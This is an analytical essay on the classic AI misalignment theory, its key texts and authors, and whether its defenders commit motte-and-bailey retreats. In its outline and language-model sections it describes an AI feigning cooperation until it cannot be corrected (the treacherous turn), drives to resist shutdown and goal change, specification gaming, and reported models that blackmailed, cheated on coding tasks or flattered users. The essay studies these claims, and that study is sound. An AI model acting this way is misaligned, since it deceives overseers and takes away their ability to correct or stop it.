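# Classic AI misalignment theory: which texts count, and do its defenders retreat to weaker claims?

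## The classic theory of AI misalignment and where it is written down

AI misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its makers or users did not intend. The classic theory of AI misalignment is a loose family of arguments, most of them older than today's chatbots, that highly capable AI would by default pursue goals harmful to people and might well kill everyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American researcher, wrote an early book-length account of it, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001). The institute he helped found in 2000, which took the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, is still the organization best known for the theory. The computer scientists Stephen Omohundro and Stuart Russell, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and many people on internet forums added to it, often while disagreeing with Yudkowsky and with each other.

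Nobody issued an authoritative statement of the theory. For most of those twenty-five years this hardly mattered, because no AI system existed that could usefully be compared with the arguments. Now that language models exist, the theory's supporters and critics compare the texts with how the models behave. They disagree about which texts state the theory and whether its defenders replace bold claims with cautious ones when the bold ones prove wrong. Both disagreements depend on what the authors wrote, for whom, and how far they agreed with each other.

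### The argument in outline

The classic theory rests mainly on five ideas. Bostrom (2012) gave the first, the orthogonality thesis, its standard wording in *The Superintelligent Will*. It holds that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so in principle nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, such as counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. A footnote limits the thesis to logical possibility and adds that giving a superintelligent machine some chosen goal might be hard in practice. The thesis implies that intelligence alone doesn't guarantee that a machine will care about the right things, but it doesn't predict which goals real machines will have.

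Instrumental convergence is the claim that many different final goals give an agent reason to seek the same means. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), Omohundro described "drives" towards self-protection, acquiring resources and guarding one's own goals against change. He defined a drive as a tendency that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts it. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he summarised the argument with the example of a machine whose goal is to play good chess, which should try to stay on because it can't play while it is off. Bostrom gave the idea its present name and described exceptions. An agent might deliberately alter its own goals so that others can trust it in a bargain, or because storing some rarely relevant part of them takes more resources than that part is worth.

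The complexity of value is the idea that no short description captures what people care about. Its best-known early text is Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), which imagines an Outcome Pump, a mindless device that keeps resetting time until a specified outcome happens. A user whose mother is trapped in a burning building sets it to increase her distance from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and flings her body into the air. When the user rules out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Each fix leaves other bad outcomes possible, and Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". He is referring to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that would reproduce all of a person's judgements, which is finite but large. In *Value is Fragile* (2009) he added that a future without "detailed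 reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals" would contain almost nothing of worth. An older version of LessWrong's *Complexity of value* compares getting values mostly right to dialling nine of ten digits correctly, which does not connect you to someone 90% similar to your friend.

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom used the term "treacherous turn" for the case where an AI behaves well only until it is strong. An AI with unwanted goals has reason to cooperate while it is weak, since people would otherwise correct it or switch it off. Once nobody can do that, the same goals give it reason to stop cooperating. A safe AI and a dangerous one that understands its position would therefore both behave well in testing.

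The fifth idea, a fast rise in capability, is older than the rest. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, trace it to the statistician I. J. Good, who proposed in 1965 that machines smart enough to improve themselves would find still further improvements and leave human intelligence far behind. Yudkowsky made speed central to his 2008 book chapter on AI risk. Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, describe a second route, which they call computing overhang. If computers keep getting cheaper for decades before anybody finds the algorithm for general intelligence, there will already be enough hardware to run it in vast numbers of copies or at great speed when it is found.

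The full argument is roughly that a capable AI does not automatically have good goals, and that good goals are complex and make up a small share of the possible ones, so a powerful AI will probably have somewhat wrong goals. Almost any wrong goal gives it reason to gather resources and resist correction, and to hide this while it is weak. If its capability rises quickly, people may have very little time to notice and fix the problem. Not every author needs every step, and several do not assume the fast rise.

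### Essays, papers, books, wikis and talks

No single book covers the literature on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue intended goals. The most useful count of that literature is in *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), for which Kirchner, Smith, Thibodeau and colleagues collected 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, a site for researchers in the field, along with 1,326 blog posts, 707 papers from the preprint server arXiv, 582 wiki pages, 494 transcripts and 23 books. They also sorted research writing into five clusters: agent alignment, alignment foundations, tool alignment, AI governance and value alignment. The figures are a snapshot, since volunteers at StampyAI have continued to maintain the program that gathers the texts. They also cover a whole research field, much of which takes the classic theory for granted or ignores it. Still, the collection has about three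 Alignment Forum posts for every preprint, and a critic who read only the books would have read 23 of more than five thousand items.

Much of the theory first appeared in forum essays. Yudkowsky wrote the Sequences, several hundred short essays, between 2006 and 2009, at first on Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson, and then on LessWrong, the forum that grew out of it. He wrote for general readers interested in reasoning well, and AI is only one of the subjects. He commits firmly to some of his claims, and introduces the central sentence of *Value is Fragile* as the one statement that draws on more of his blog writing than any other. But he can change an essay whenever he likes. In May 2024 he added a note at the top of *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, objecting that people were misreading it as a claim about what a superintelligence could not understand. The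 note is signed and dated, so readers can tell it apart from the 2007 text, but a critic who quotes the essay now is quoting a page that includes his objection.

The Alignment Forum had a narrower audience. According to the EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* entry, it officially launched in October 2018 so that leading researchers could discuss new ideas and newcomers could find a way into the field. Posts written for that purpose are often unfinished ideas that the author wants comments on, so it would be odd to hold someone to a post as one might hold them to a book.

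A paper's wording is fixed once it is in print, though drafts circulate. The version of the drives paper on Omohundro's own site is marked as revised on 25 January 2008, just before the proceedings of the first conference on artificial general intelligence came out. Yudkowsky's long chapter, *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008), appeared in an Oxford volume for readers concerned with all kinds of catastrophes, and the licence on his draft allows anyone to copy it unaltered. In 2011 he restated the case about human values in a short conference paper for AI researchers. MIRI's research agendas of 2014 and 2016 were written for specialists and consist largely of open technical problems, so they commit their authors mainly to the view that those problems matter. Papers tend to be the most careful of the texts, and include details that speakers leave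 out of talks, such as Bostrom's footnote on logical possibility. But a paper may not contain the argument that people expect to find in it. One LessWrong commenter searched the 44 pages of Yudkowsky's chapter for an argument under discussion and found nothing much like it. In the closest passage, Yudkowsky explained why AI risk can't be estimated from statistics the way the risk of asteroid strikes can.

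Books pass through editors, reach the widest public and are hard to take back, but some commit their authors to their claims much more firmly than others. Bostrom warns in the preface to *Superintelligence* that many of its points are probably wrong. Much of Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) describes a remedy, machines that stay uncertain about what people prefer and learn it from human behaviour. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which leaves little room for retreat. The founders of the AI company Mechanize, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), call it the nearest thing to a canonical case in their hostile essay *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. Part of the book's evidence is in an online appendix, though, which Yudkowsky and Soares can revise long after publication.

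The wikis are the hardest texts to cite precisely. Arbital was a site for explanatory articles that Yudkowsky and others started in the mid-2010s. He wrote many of its pages on alignment, and it supplied 223 of the wiki pages in the 2022 count. Members of the LessWrong forum can edit its wiki. Both served as reference works for people already following the discussion. LessWrong's older entry on complexity of value defined the idea by Kolmogorov complexity. Its present entry, *Complexity of value*, has the same text as Arbital's page of that name, which explains the idea through the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that people value for their own sake and says that the list would not fit on one page of Python code. The two definitions are closely related, but an undated citation to "the LessWrong wiki" could refer to either, and when a page has had several editors, it is doubtful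 who is committed to its claims.

The boldest phrasing appears in talks and dialogues. In the transcript of his talk *The Basic AI Drives* (2009), Omohundro tells a workshop that almost every sufficiently powerful AI system will converge on a particular architecture. He also says that he can give only the basic structure in ten minutes, and refers the audience to the paper for the rest. He revised the transcript for clarity and approved it, so it is fair to hold him to it, though perhaps not while ignoring the paper. Dialogues need even more care, since half of a dialogue is someone else's view. MIRI published one as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), in which "foom" means a very fast rise in capability, which Yudkowsky expects and Hanson does not.

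### How far the authors agree

Hanson disagreed about more than speed. In the LessWrong comments under *Value is Fragile*, he reports that he has read and considered all of Yudkowsky's posts and still rejects "this his grand conclusion". He asks whether, if Yudkowsky is right, the universe was terribly lucky to have produced human-like values. Yudkowsky answers that evolution's path looks fortunate because people judge it by the values it gave them. The exchange is good evidence that the argument failed to persuade a close and patient reader, but weaker evidence about unity among proponents, since Hanson was never a proponent.

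Texts on the same side of the debate also differ from one another. Bostrom credits Omohundro with pioneering work on convergent goals but objects to the word "drive", because it suggests a psychological tug that willpower can resist. He points out that filling out a tax return serves most people's goals, yet nobody has a drive to do it. He says his account also differs from Omohundro's in more substantial ways, though the underlying idea is the same. MIRI's own position has varied too. In an early introduction to the subject, MIRI says it is not trying to predict whether the arrival of advanced AI will go well or badly. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) puts the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively.

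The widest comparison is the *Threat Model Literature Review*, published in 2022 by the AGI Safety team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The team summarised ten threat models, which are accounts of how misaligned AI could lead to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably bad and permanent. They sorted the models by technical cause and by path to catastrophe. DeepMind's companion post, *Clarifying AI X-risk*, defines the two causes. In specification gaming, bad feedback during training teaches the system to do what scores well instead of what people wanted. In goal misgeneralisation, the feedback may be fine, but in new situations the system competently pursues some other goal. The path to catastrophe is either a misaligned system that seeks power or many interacting systems that people have come to depend on and cannot easily stop.

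Five of the ten models combine specification gaming with goal misgeneralisation and end in power-seeking: those of Joseph Carlsmith, Ajeya Cotra, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah, and one of two by Paul Christiano. Three more also end in power-seeking but have a single cause, which is goal misgeneralisation for Soares and Evan Hubinger and specification gaming for Michael Cohen and colleagues. The remaining two, from Andrew Critch and again Christiano, start with specification gaming and end in the interaction of many systems. In Critch's story, which has no villain, competitive pressure leads companies to automate one kind of job after another until a largely automated economy uses up the resources that people need to live. It makes no difference which firm or which AI goes first. Christiano offers his two stories as more realistic than the familiar one in which a hostile machine surprises everyone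 and quickly takes over the world, and in both he assumes that AI improves continuously. Soares expects something close to the opposite. He thinks a system's abilities will suddenly generalise across many fields, and that existing alignment methods will stop working for much the same reason.

DeepMind concluded that alignment researchers agree more than their disputes suggest, and that they differ mainly over how hard the problem is and what would count as solving it. That seems a fair description of the ten models, but the oldest of them dates from 2019. Omohundro's paper, the Sequences and *Superintelligence* are not among them, so DeepMind found agreement only among recent authors, who mostly had modern machine learning in view. The team's consensus model starts from large models tuned with human feedback, which no text from 2008 describes. Even the support for this model is qualified,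 since a later note on the post endorses it but expresses uncertainty about whether systems of this type will become goal-directed enough to deceive their makers.

People who largely agree on where the danger lies can still disagree widely about how hard the problem is. Carlsmith broke the argument into six claims, assigned each a probability and arrived at about 5% for an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070, an estimate he has since raised to more than 10%. This isn't directly comparable with MIRI's 90%, because Carlsmith's figure has a deadline and includes the possibility that nobody manages to build such systems in time, while MIRI's is conditional on governments failing to step in. Carlsmith put the chance that building the systems would be feasible by 2070 at 65%, but dividing his original 5% by that raises it only to about 8%, still roughly a tenth of MIRI's figure.

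### How language models sent people back to the old texts

A language model begins as an untrained neural network, which is a very large set of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, developers have it predict each next word or piece of a word in a huge amount of text. After each batch, an algorithm called gradient descent adjusts the numbers slightly to improve the predictions. The resulting model can continue almost any kind of text. Developers then tune it into an assistant. People write sample answers or rank the model's own, and reinforcement learning from human feedback shifts the model towards answers that people rate highly. More recent training adds reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as programming. Nobody writes out a complete list of human values at any stage. Yet a chatbot asked how to get someone's mother out of a burning building does not propose blowing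 up the building, and it can explain why that would be a bad idea. Many readers had understood the older essays as predictions of trouble here, so they went back and reread them. Barnett and colleagues complain that Yudkowsky and Soares neither anticipated language models nor predicted that systems this capable would be easy to make friendly, and that they have since treated every new observation as compatible with their original beliefs.

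MIRI interprets the same behaviour differently. It argues that a system can pass an ethics test without having human values, and that this kind of training shapes surface behaviour while leaving the underlying goals unknown. MIRI's emphasis has changed since the Outcome Pump story. It now considers choosing the right goal less difficult than putting any particular goal into a machine, which developers cannot do reliably. Yudkowsky and Soares also point to a model that resorted to blackmail, another that regularly cheated on coding tasks, and an update that made ChatGPT grossly flattering. They take these as signs of alien drives, whereas Barnett and colleagues see the same failings as distinctly human.

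## What a motte-and-bailey charge claims

People who accuse a theory's defenders of swapping a bold claim for a cautious one often call the move a motte-and-bailey. The term comes from the philosopher Nicholas Shackel. In *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology* (2005), he analyses five rhetorical manoeuvres that he thinks postmodernists rely on, including the motte-and-bailey doctrine, rather than refuting the writers one by one. He uses "postmodernist" broadly, for anyone who holds that rationality is whatever we make it and so can't constrain us from outside.

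### The castle, and Foucault on truth

Shackel describes the castle as a stone tower on a mound (the motte) surrounded by open land (the bailey), with a ditch or other barrier around both. The tower is dark and dank, and nobody would live there by choice. It exists because people want the land. The ditch can stop a small raid. When a large force attacks, the defenders abandon the land, stay in the tower until the attackers give up, and then return.

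The bailey is a claim that its proponent wants to hold but can't defend well, and the motte is a claim that is easy to defend but that the proponent doesn't much want. Writers on the subject confuse readers by using "strong" for both, since the bailey says more and the motte is harder to attack. Calling the bailey the "bold" claim and the motte the "cautious" claim avoids this confusion.

The simplest case is what Shackel calls a Troll's Truism, a mildly ambiguous statement with one reading that is trivially true and another that is exciting but false. The true reading can make the false one seem credible. "Morality is socially constructed" sounds like radical relativism until the speaker explains that "morality" means people's beliefs about right and wrong. Hardly anyone would deny that those beliefs are partly a social product.

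Shackel's fullest example is the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who wrote that truth is already power and that political and economic institutions produce it. Foucault also defined "truth" as a system of ordered procedures for producing, regulating and circulating statements. Shackel takes one of the exciting passages and replaces every "truth" with this definition. The resulting remarks about how institutions influence which statements circulate are ordinary and may well be right, but they are no longer about truth.

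Perhaps, though, Foucault was offering a theory of truth and not a new meaning for the word. Shackel considers this and argues that the theory would be false. He borrows a requirement from the logician Alfred Tarski, that any theory of truth must imply, for each sentence, that the sentence is true if and only if things are as it says. The argument then runs:

1. A sentence is true if and only if society has manufactured the belief it expresses. (This is the theory.)
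2. "The sun revolves around the earth" is true if and only if the sun revolves around the earth. (This is Tarski's requirement.)
3. In the astronomer Ptolemy's day, society had manufactured the belief that the sun revolves around the earth.
4. So in Ptolemy's day the sun revolved around the earth.

Since the conclusion is absurd, Foucault's statements are false if they are about truth and mundane if they are about something else. Shackel thinks they appeal to readers who take them both ways at once. He numbers fourteen expressions in one passage and finds that eight need the redefined sense, three need the ordinary sense, and three could have either.

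This shows that a cautious reading was available to Foucault, but not that he used it to escape a critic. Shackel writes only that Foucault "may" or "can" retreat. Shackel's example of an actual retreat is the literary theorist Stanley Fish. The physicist Alan Sokal had published a hoax paper denying that the external world has properties independent of humanity, a denial Shackel takes to be standard postmodernist doctrine. Fish replied that of course the world is real, and that only the vocabularies we use to describe it are socially constructed.

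Shackel defines a motte-and-bailey doctrine in two ways that don't quite match. In one sentence, a theory qualifies just by having a dull, defensible core with exciting, poorly defended claims around it. That describes most theories that are still growing, including good ones. A few lines later, he says such a doctrine survives by "systematic vacillation" between the two, which means its defenders must use the retreat, not just have it available. He also calls the diagnosis "invariably fatal", which is plausible only when defenders do vacillate.

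### How the term spread, and Shackel's correction

Few people outside philosophy used the term until 2014, when the blogger Scott Alexander wrote about the language of social-justice movements and a reader told him that Shackel had already described the tactic. Other bloggers shared the post, including Pollack (2014), who praised the metaphor in *Motte And Bailey*. That September, Shackel responded on an Oxford blog to the term's sudden spread, mainly to correct a mistake about what kind of thing he had named.

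Some people called a motte-and-bailey doctrine a fallacy, and others called it a strategic equivocation. Shackel disagreed with both. He argued that a fallacy is an invalid argument, whereas a doctrine is a body of propositions. Equivocation means changing a term's meaning where it should stay fixed, and moving from the bold propositions to the cautious ones generally doesn't require that. Shackel took part of the blame for the confusion because he had said that one can build a motte-and-bailey doctrine out of Troll's Truisms, which do work by equivocation.

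People can use a motte-and-bailey doctrine to commit fallacies. The basic fallacy is to offer arguments for the cautious claim as if they supported the bold one, and its crudest form is "Motte, therefore Bailey". Shackel thinks the distinction between the doctrine and the fallacy matters in practice, because committing a fallacy requires someone to make a single argument, whereas many adherents of a doctrine can assert different parts of it.

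In November 2014 Alexander explained the idea again in *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte*, saying that he hadn't explained it very well the first time. This is the version most people know. In it, you make a bold, controversial statement. When somebody challenges it, you retreat to an obvious one, say that this is what you meant all along, and treat the challenger as silly. When the argument is over, you go back to the bold statement. Alexander still called this a fallacy, although Shackel had explained two months earlier why it isn't one.

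One of Alexander's six examples is close to AI. He writes that some people predict a singularity with certainty because the word only means a time when technology has become too strange to imagine. Everywhere else, they use it to mean a specific intelligence explosion scenario, which needs far more evidence. Alexander doesn't name or quote anyone here, so the example illustrates the pattern but doesn't show that any particular person followed it. By 2020 the label was common in American political argument. RealClearInvestigations' *The Motte and Bailey* (2020) described the tactic as a weapon of choice in hashtag disputes, and quoted Shackel as saying that many people use it for many different doctrines.

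### What the charge has to prove

Shackel's vacillation and Alexander's conversation together give five conditions. Someone who makes the charge has to show that:

1. The speaker asserted the bold claim.
2. The bold claim did work that the cautious claim cannot do.
3. Under attack, the speaker offered the cautious claim as what they had meant all along.
4. The attack did hit the bold claim.
5. The bold claim returned afterwards.

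An invented case meets all of them. "The river will flood the town this winter," Vera tells her neighbours, "so sell your house now." Tom answers that the reservoir upstream is empty and can hold more rain than has fallen in any winter on record. "All I've ever said is that rivers sometimes flood," Vera says. "Do you deny it?" Tom doesn't, and he goes home. The next morning Vera urges another neighbour to sell before the flood comes.

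To meet the first condition, a critic needs the speaker's own words and enough of the surrounding text to see how the speaker qualified them. Shackel presents Peter Berger and Thomas Luckmann's *The Social Construction of Reality* as one of the first examples of the move, since they say early in the book that they mean the construction of belief. The example seems weak, because the cautious meaning was in print before anyone attacked, and anyone who read the early pages would have seen it. The charge would be stronger if the rest of the book relied on the title's bold meaning, but Shackel doesn't discuss whether it does.

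Shackel's crossing-out of "truth" is a good way to test whether an argument needed its bold claim. The reader substitutes the cautious claim wherever the bold one appeared and sees which conclusions still follow. Vera's advice to sell a house this winter needed the bold claim, because the fact that rivers sometimes flood is no reason to sell. If she had only advised people to check their insurance, the cautious claim would have been enough, and it would be hard to say what the bold one added.

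The retreat is objectionable because of the words "all along" in the third condition. People constantly narrow their claims, and they should, but Vera misreports what she claimed before. She may not be lying, since people misremember what they said. A critic with dated texts can check her account without knowing her motives. Shackel treats the move as dishonest, though he admits it is hard to convict anyone of an intellectual wrong.

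The fourth condition is that the critic's argument is good and addresses the bold claim, which here is Vera's prediction of a flood. If Tom had misread the reservoir figures, her prediction would still stand, and she would do no harm by repeating it. The fifth condition excludes people who retreat to the weaker claim and stay with it. It also has to exclude people who return to the bold claim because of new evidence. If the dam cracks in December and Vera gives that as her reason for predicting a flood again, she is defending the bold claim, which is what her critics wanted from her.

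### Moves that people confuse with it

People new to the term "motte-and-bailey" often suspect that it is a new name for something familiar. In *The motte-and-bailey fallacy*, Jamal (2023) asked on a philosophy forum whether the term adds anything to older ones. One early reply said it was essentially the straw man fallacy, and others said it was moving the goalposts. The example of Vera and Tom can show how a motte-and-bailey differs from both.

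**Honest revision.** "You're right about the reservoir," says Vera. "I was wrong about this winter. I do still think the river could flood one day." She stops telling people to sell. She ends with the same cautious claim as the first Vera, so a critic who compared only their first and last statements couldn't tell them apart. But this Vera admits the change and doesn't return to the stronger claim. Revisions in print are seldom so clear, because authors often narrow a claim without saying so, which is a fault, though a smaller one than denying the change.

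Someone who corrects a misreading isn't retreating from a bold claim, because they never made it. Suppose Vera says, "The river could flood this winter, so check your insurance." Tom objects that she says it will flood, and most winters it doesn't. Vera replies that she said it could. This sounds like a motte-and-bailey because in both cases the speaker says "that isn't what I meant", and only the original wording can settle which it is. Yudkowsky presents his 2024 note on *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* as a correction of this sort, and judging it requires going back to what he wrote in 2007 and what he used it to argue. Where the wording is ambiguous, the speaker's advice is often the best guide. For example, someone who tells people to sell their houses probably didn't mean only that a flood was possible.

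**Moving the goalposts** means changing the test for a claim after seeing the result. Suppose Vera predicts that the river will flood by March. March comes and the streets are dry, but the baker's cellar is damp, and Vera says she counts water in a cellar as a flood. She still says that she predicted a flood and that it came, but she has changed what counts as one. Critics can do this too. Tom says he will believe Vera if she shows him one flood in the records, but when she finds one from 1953, he says one proves nothing and asks for three.

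Moving the goalposts overlaps with the motte-and-bailey, because redefining "flood" also makes the claim more cautious. Palomar College's *Rhetorical Ploys* treats "definitional retreat" and "moving the goal posts" as the same thing, and classifies it as a ploy rather than a fallacy. But the two accusations need different evidence. To show that someone moved the goalposts, a critic must find a test that the speaker had accepted beforehand. A motte-and-bailey charge doesn't need such a test, but the critic must show that the speaker returned to the bold claim.

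Equivocation, in which a word changes its meaning within one argument, differs from a motte-and-bailey. Suppose Vera says, "The bank floods every spring. Nobody should keep money in a place that floods. So take your money out of the bank." She uses "bank" in two senses, but nobody has attacked her claim and she hasn't retreated from it. A speaker can also retreat without equivocating. When Vera moved from "the river will flood this winter" to "rivers sometimes flood" in the earlier example, every word kept its meaning. Using every term consistently is therefore not enough to answer a motte-and-bailey charge.

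A weak man is a position that somebody holds but that doesn't represent the view under discussion, whereas a straw man is a position that nobody holds. Suppose Otto says a flood will drown the whole town this week, while Vera and the others worried about flooding say only that the river could flood this winter. Tom dismisses them all because of Otto's claim, and when Vera explains what the rest of them said, he accuses her of retreating. If Vera never endorsed Otto's claim, she hasn't changed her position, and Tom has chosen the easiest opponent to attack.

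Alexander calls this the mirror image of a motte-and-bailey, because the attacker substitutes a position that is easier to attack, while in a motte-and-bailey the defender substitutes one that is easier to defend. Two people who know both terms can keep accusing each other indefinitely. His remedy is to drop the disputed label and debate a specific proposition, so that it should be obvious when somebody changes the subject. If it is even slightly difficult to tell who is making which move, he thinks, the discussion went wrong several steps earlier. This is good advice for a live conversation, where one person can ask the other exactly what she is predicting, but it helps less with essays from 2007, whose writers can now restate their claims only after seeing how things turned out.

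### Objections to making the charge

Randy Harris, a professor of rhetoric, criticized the term before the article that made it known appeared in print. Shackel presented a paper called *Two Rhetorical Manoeuvres* at a conference on argumentation in Windsor, Ontario, in May 2003, and Harris (2003) replied in *Commentary on Shackel*. In a passage that Jamal quotes, Harris applies the castle image to Shackel himself, calling him "just as guilty of avoiding a true fight" because he retreats to a siege engine when he could meet his opponents in the bailey. Jamal takes the point to be about charity. An accuser can place a speaker in the bailey by reading them uncharitably, and then treat any protest as a retreat.

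Shackel's own writing partly supports this objection. The 2005 article offers its labels as additions to "a vocabulary of dismissal", and the retreat it attributes to Foucault is hypothetical. Under the 2014 post, Shackel told a commenter that one way for postmodernists to retreat is to complain that a critic has attributed something absurd to them. No doubt some do, but people whom a critic has really misread make the same complaint, and if it counts as evidence of guilt then nobody can answer the charge. A critic can avoid this problem by quoting the bold claim and arguing against it before saying anything about retreats. Harris's objection seems right about how people often use the charge, but it doesn't apply to a critic who has done this.

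The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell defends effective altruism, a movement that encourages people to use evidence to do as much good as they can, against a motte-and-bailey charge. Critics say that its members retreat from an extreme utilitarianism, on which everyone's interests govern every choice, to the truism that doing more good is better. Chappell replies that the truism is what he wants people to accept. He says most people don't make efficiently promoting the general good even one of their projects in life, and he would be satisfied if more of them did. He accuses the critics of a "schmotte-and-bailey", in which they pretend that a view effective altruists have long advocated is a dull fallback and invent a bold claim to go with it.

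Chappell proposes two tests: whether the proponent is satisfied if you accept only the cautious claim (the motte), and whether they need the bold claim (the bailey) to meet the commitments of their view. The second is close to asking whether the argument needed the bold claim because the cautious one wasn't enough. The first is new and useful because Shackel's picture assumes that nobody wants the motte, which is false for some views. A claim can be easy to defend and still matter a great deal if most people ignore it. Anybody can say they are satisfied, though, so it is better to look at what they go on to recommend. Chappell also likes utilitarianism and defends it when that is the topic, but this is no evidence of vacillation. A person may hold both a modest view and an ambitious one, so long as they don't use arguments for the modest view to support the ambitious one, or deny holding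 the ambitious one when it is challenged.

The philosophy of science adds a different kind of complication. Boudry's doctoral thesis, *Here be Dragons* (2011), has a chapter on how people make beliefs immune to evidence, based on a paper he wrote with Johan Braeckman. It distinguishes an immunizing strategy, which is an argument that defenders bring in from outside to protect a belief system, from an epistemic defence mechanism, which is a feature of the belief system itself that has the same effect. The chapter includes Shackel's doctrine among the "deflationary revisions", in which defenders of a theory that looked specific and exciting say, once it is in trouble, that it meant something much weaker.

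The philosopher André Kukla had described the same manoeuvre in 2000 and named its two halves separately. In a "switcheroo" you argue for a weak version of a hypothesis and then behave as if you had established a strong one, which is Shackel's "Motte, therefore Bailey". In a "reverse switcheroo" you put forward the strong version and, when it meets objections, pretend that you meant the weak one all along. Kukla adds that a person can maintain an indefensible position forever by alternating the two.

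Boudry's best case is Michael Behe, an advocate of intelligent design, who calls a biological system irreducibly complex if it stops working when any one part is missing. Many systems fit this definition. Behe concludes that natural selection could not have built them, since any precursor lacking a part would not have functioned. But a precursor might have done some other job, and evolution often puts existing parts to new uses. When critics raise this objection, according to Boudry, Behe retreats to the plain observation that some systems stop working when they lose a part, then later returns to using the concept as though it were a serious problem for evolution. Freud's retreat over the libido is similar up to a point. He insisted that all neuroses had a sexual cause, and when shell-shocked soldiers of the First World War didn't fit, he stretched "libido" to cover a general self-love.

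Defending a theory against awkward evidence isn't wrong in itself. Boudry accepts the philosopher Imre Lakatos's view that every scientific research programme surrounds its central claims with a protective belt of auxiliary hypotheses, which scientists adjust when a prediction fails. Early adjustments can look respectable, and often there is no clear point at which a series of them becomes an evasion. A run of changes counts against a programme when they only protect the theory and lead to nothing new. So when an author narrows a claim after a failed prediction, one test is whether the narrower claim predicts anything that its rivals don't.

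People can also shield a theory from evidence without retreating to a weaker claim. Conspiracy theorists rarely weaken their claims. When investigators find nothing, the theorists take it as a sign that the conspirators hid the evidence well. They aren't committing a motte-and-bailey, because they keep defending the strong claim, but no evidence can change their minds. A critic who thinks a theory is irrefutable therefore has to argue for that separately from the motte-and-bailey charge, and defenders who have never swapped one claim for another still need to explain what would change their minds.

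## Whether the charge can be made against a group of authors

All five conditions for a motte-and-bailey charge concern a single speaker, but the classic theory has dozens of authors. Suppose Otto tells the town's residents to sell their homes because the river will flood this winter, while Vera has only ever said that it could. On Monday Tom uses the reservoir figures to argue against Otto's prediction. On Tuesday he puts the same argument to Vera, who answers truthfully that she never predicted a flood. On Wednesday Otto again tells people to sell. Neither has changed position, but Tom thinks of them both as "the flood people", so to him it looks like a retreat to the weaker claim and a return to the stronger one.

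A reader who objects to MIRI's estimate of the chance of extinction from AI may be told that Carlsmith's was far lower. Though MIRI and Carlsmith disagree, the reply can easily feel like one theory's defenders retreating to a weaker claim.

Alexander's *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte*, the best-known account of the tactic, encourages readers to accuse groups of it. One of its examples is a religious group that acts as though God parts seas and heals the sick, then tells atheists that "God" is just a name for the beauty and order of the universe. Alexander doesn't say whether the same believers do both, and in a real congregation they might well be different people.

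### Why an innocent member can't clear the group

In *Against accusing people of motte and bailey* (2018), Kaj Sotala, who writes on LessWrong, accepts that the tactic is real but can't remember a single discussion that the accusation improved. He invents a conversation modelled on several he has had. A critic dismisses LessWrong's approach to reasoning, saying it bases everything on explicit calculation. Sotala replies with links to articles in which members of the forum say that emotion and intuition matter too. The critic answers that those articles are just the motte, and that the members really recommend calculating everything. After that, more links can't help, because the critic will call those articles the motte too.

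He then describes a harder case with three groups. Members of group A always make and defend a sensible claim, members of group B always make and defend a crazy one, and members of group C make the crazy claim but retreat to the sensible one when challenged. A member of A who says "we have never believed that" can prove it with links. The accuser can answer with links to members of C doing what the accusation describes, and both are right. People rarely announce which group they belong to, so members of A can't easily distance themselves from the others.

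The charge might be hard to settle even when the claims come from separate organisations. Sotala points out that the youth wings of Finnish political parties often make more radical claims than the parties themselves. He suspects that this is partly deliberate and partly because the members are younger. Outsiders can't tell how much of it is deliberate, which helps a party that wants to deny responsibility. When a commenter suggested that the only real mistake is to accuse members of A or B of what C does, Sotala agreed but added that the accusation can be basically impossible to disprove. The accused would have to show that A and B exist and aren't a ploy by people who all belong to C.

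This seems right about arguments in which nobody quotes anybody, but it is less convincing about a written literature. A critic can often place an author in one of the three groups by comparing what the author published before an objection with what the author said after it. Bostrom, for instance, limited the orthogonality thesis to logical possibility in the paper that gave it its standard wording, so he belongs in group A on that claim. Sorting authors this way is slow and has to be done one claim at a time, since someone could be in A about orthogonality and in C about how fast AI will improve, but the accuser can do it before making the accusation. Sotala himself warns that accusers may put themselves in a position where nothing could change their minds, but he doesn't say that nobody should ever make the charge.

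### Twelve speakers and one remedy

*Motte/bailey doctrine is often a byproduct of distributed argumentation* (2020) describes the sort of crowd that gathers on social media, in which twelve people defend four claims. Three defend a bold claim, three a slightly different bold claim, four a cautious claim, and two a near-copy of the cautious one. They formed their opinions more or less independently. A critic arguing with all of them will keep running into what feels like evasion, though possibly nobody is evading anything.

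According to the post, Alexander's advice to drop the disputed label and debate a specific proposition doesn't work here because it requires a discussion between two or three people. A critic can't make the other twelve agree on which proposition to defend. The post offers no solution. A footnote gives readers an extra-credit assignment, which is to design a bold and a cautious claim for their favourite cause, arrange for different people to believe each, and get them all to gather in the same places. If this were done well, the resulting crowd would look the same from outside as one that formed by accident.

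Small differences between similar claims matter a lot in the classic theory. Soares expects an AI's abilities to generalise suddenly across many fields, whereas Christiano assumes continuous improvement, though both describe an eventual catastrophe. Evidence that AI improves smoothly counts against Soares's account but not Christiano's. If the discussion was about Soares, a defender who answers that evidence by citing Christiano has changed the subject, but Christiano hasn't retreated, because he never held the position under attack.

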